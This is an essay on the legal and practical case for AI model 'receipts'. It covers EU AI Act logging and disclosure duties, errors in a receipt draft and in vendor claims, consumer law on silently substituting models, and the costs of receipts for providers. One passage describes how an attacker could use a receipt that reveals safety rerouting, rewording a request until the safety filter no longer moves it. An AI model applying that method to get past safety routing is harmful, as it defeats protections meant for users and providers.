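The EU AI Act requires logs for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Gomes Marques's draft summarises the relevant articles:

- Article 12 requires these systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

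The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amendment moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). An ordinary shopping assistant would probably not be high-risk anyway.

The logging articles do not require a digital signature or a receipt for the customer. Gomes Marques accepts that there are valid ways to keep logs other than receipts. The draft also states that its receipts have no special status as legal evidence in the EU.

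Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. As passed in 2024, the Act applied this requirement from 2 August 2026. A notice such as "You are chatting with an AI assistant" could satisfy the requirement without naming a model.

None of these duties requires a provider to tell the dishwasher buyer which model wrote a reply. The duties for financial firms in Gomes Marques's EU section, which concern the handling of computer incidents, don't require it either. That section covers only selected laws, so a law it leaves out could require disclosure. A contract could also require it, and a business that needs a particular model has good reason to ask for that term.

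### Compliance claims by receipt vendors

Companies that sell receipts may present them as a way to comply with these laws. Such claims need checking against the laws, because even one vendor's documents can contradict each other.

*An IETF profile for AI agent compliance receipts* (Gomes Marques), an article about an early version of the draft, says that Article 12(2)(c) requires companies to monitor high-risk systems and detect substantial modifications. Version 08 of the draft instead places substantial modifications under Article 12(2)(a) and describes (c) as covering the monitoring of a system in use. The article also links a five-year storage period to DORA, the EU law on financial firms' computer systems. Version 08 says that Article 17 of DORA sets no uniform period, and it takes the five years from other financial rules.

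The "IETF profile" in that article's title is an individual draft that the IETF has not approved, so the title could also mislead readers.

The draft says that companies "MUST" keep certain health-related receipts for six years. Gomes Marques acknowledges that the US health-data security rule sets no explicit retention period for individual audit records, and reaches six years by analogy with the rule's requirement for policy documents. A company that deleted the receipts sooner would break the rules of the receipt format, but not necessarily the law.

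### When substitution could be deceptive

General consumer law may offer more help than the AI Act. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. The commission usually considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics in ways that could affect what they buy.

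A reseller that charged for GPT-4o-mini and knowingly supplied a small open model would seem to be an easy case under either law, because the customer chose the product by name and the substitute did much worse on mathematics. An 8-bit copy is harder to judge. If it performs almost identically, the provider could argue that the difference would not have changed anyone's decision, although a customer who paid extra for full precision could disagree.

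A provider's legal defence of safety routing depends largely on what it disclosed and when. A notice beside each rerouted reply gives it a strong defence. A sentence deep in the terms of service may not, especially if the app's menu still shows the model the customer selected. The ChatGPT subscribers who objected to silent switching in 2025 could have argued that they were not adequately informed.

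In any such case, a signed receipt would prove what the provider claimed, but the customer would still need evidence that a different model answered, perhaps from the provider's internal records.

### The case for and against issuing receipts

Providers are probably more concerned about liability for receipts than about the computing costs, which can be small. If a configuration error sent a million requests to the wrong model, the provider would have signed a million false statements. Customers could argue that they paid for those requests and need to know about the error. A contract could limit the provider's risk by setting a fixed refund for honest mistakes.

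Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosing receipts than to disclosing a hash of the model's weights. The hash does not reveal the weights, but a large collection of receipts could show competitors how often a provider changes models or moves traffic to cheaper ones. Customers would be less willing to accept secrecy about cheaper models if they had paid for the expensive one. The provider could give each customer only their own receipts and let an auditor see the rest.

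A more serious difficulty is that receipts can help attackers get around safety routing. If a receipt shows that a safety filter moved a request to another model, an attacker can keep rewording the request until the filter no longer moves it. Anthropic already accepts some of this risk by labelling the model that answered. A provider could leave the reason for a switch out of the receipt, but an attacker could still guess it from the changed model name.

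Providers also want to improve their models without negotiating every update. A receipt that states the exact version still lets them do so, but it makes each change visible, and customers whose software stops working may complain. For a hospital that has tested one version, seeing the change is the main benefit of the receipt. A provider could let such customers stay on a fixed version for an agreed period and update everyone else as usual.

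Some providers may decide that receipts are worth these costs. A developer's signature would help customers catch resellers who sell a cheap model under the developer's name, and so protect the developer's reputation. Large customers could make receipts a condition of their contracts. Individual buyers have much less bargaining power and will probably get receipts only if a bank, a phone maker or a regulator insists on them.
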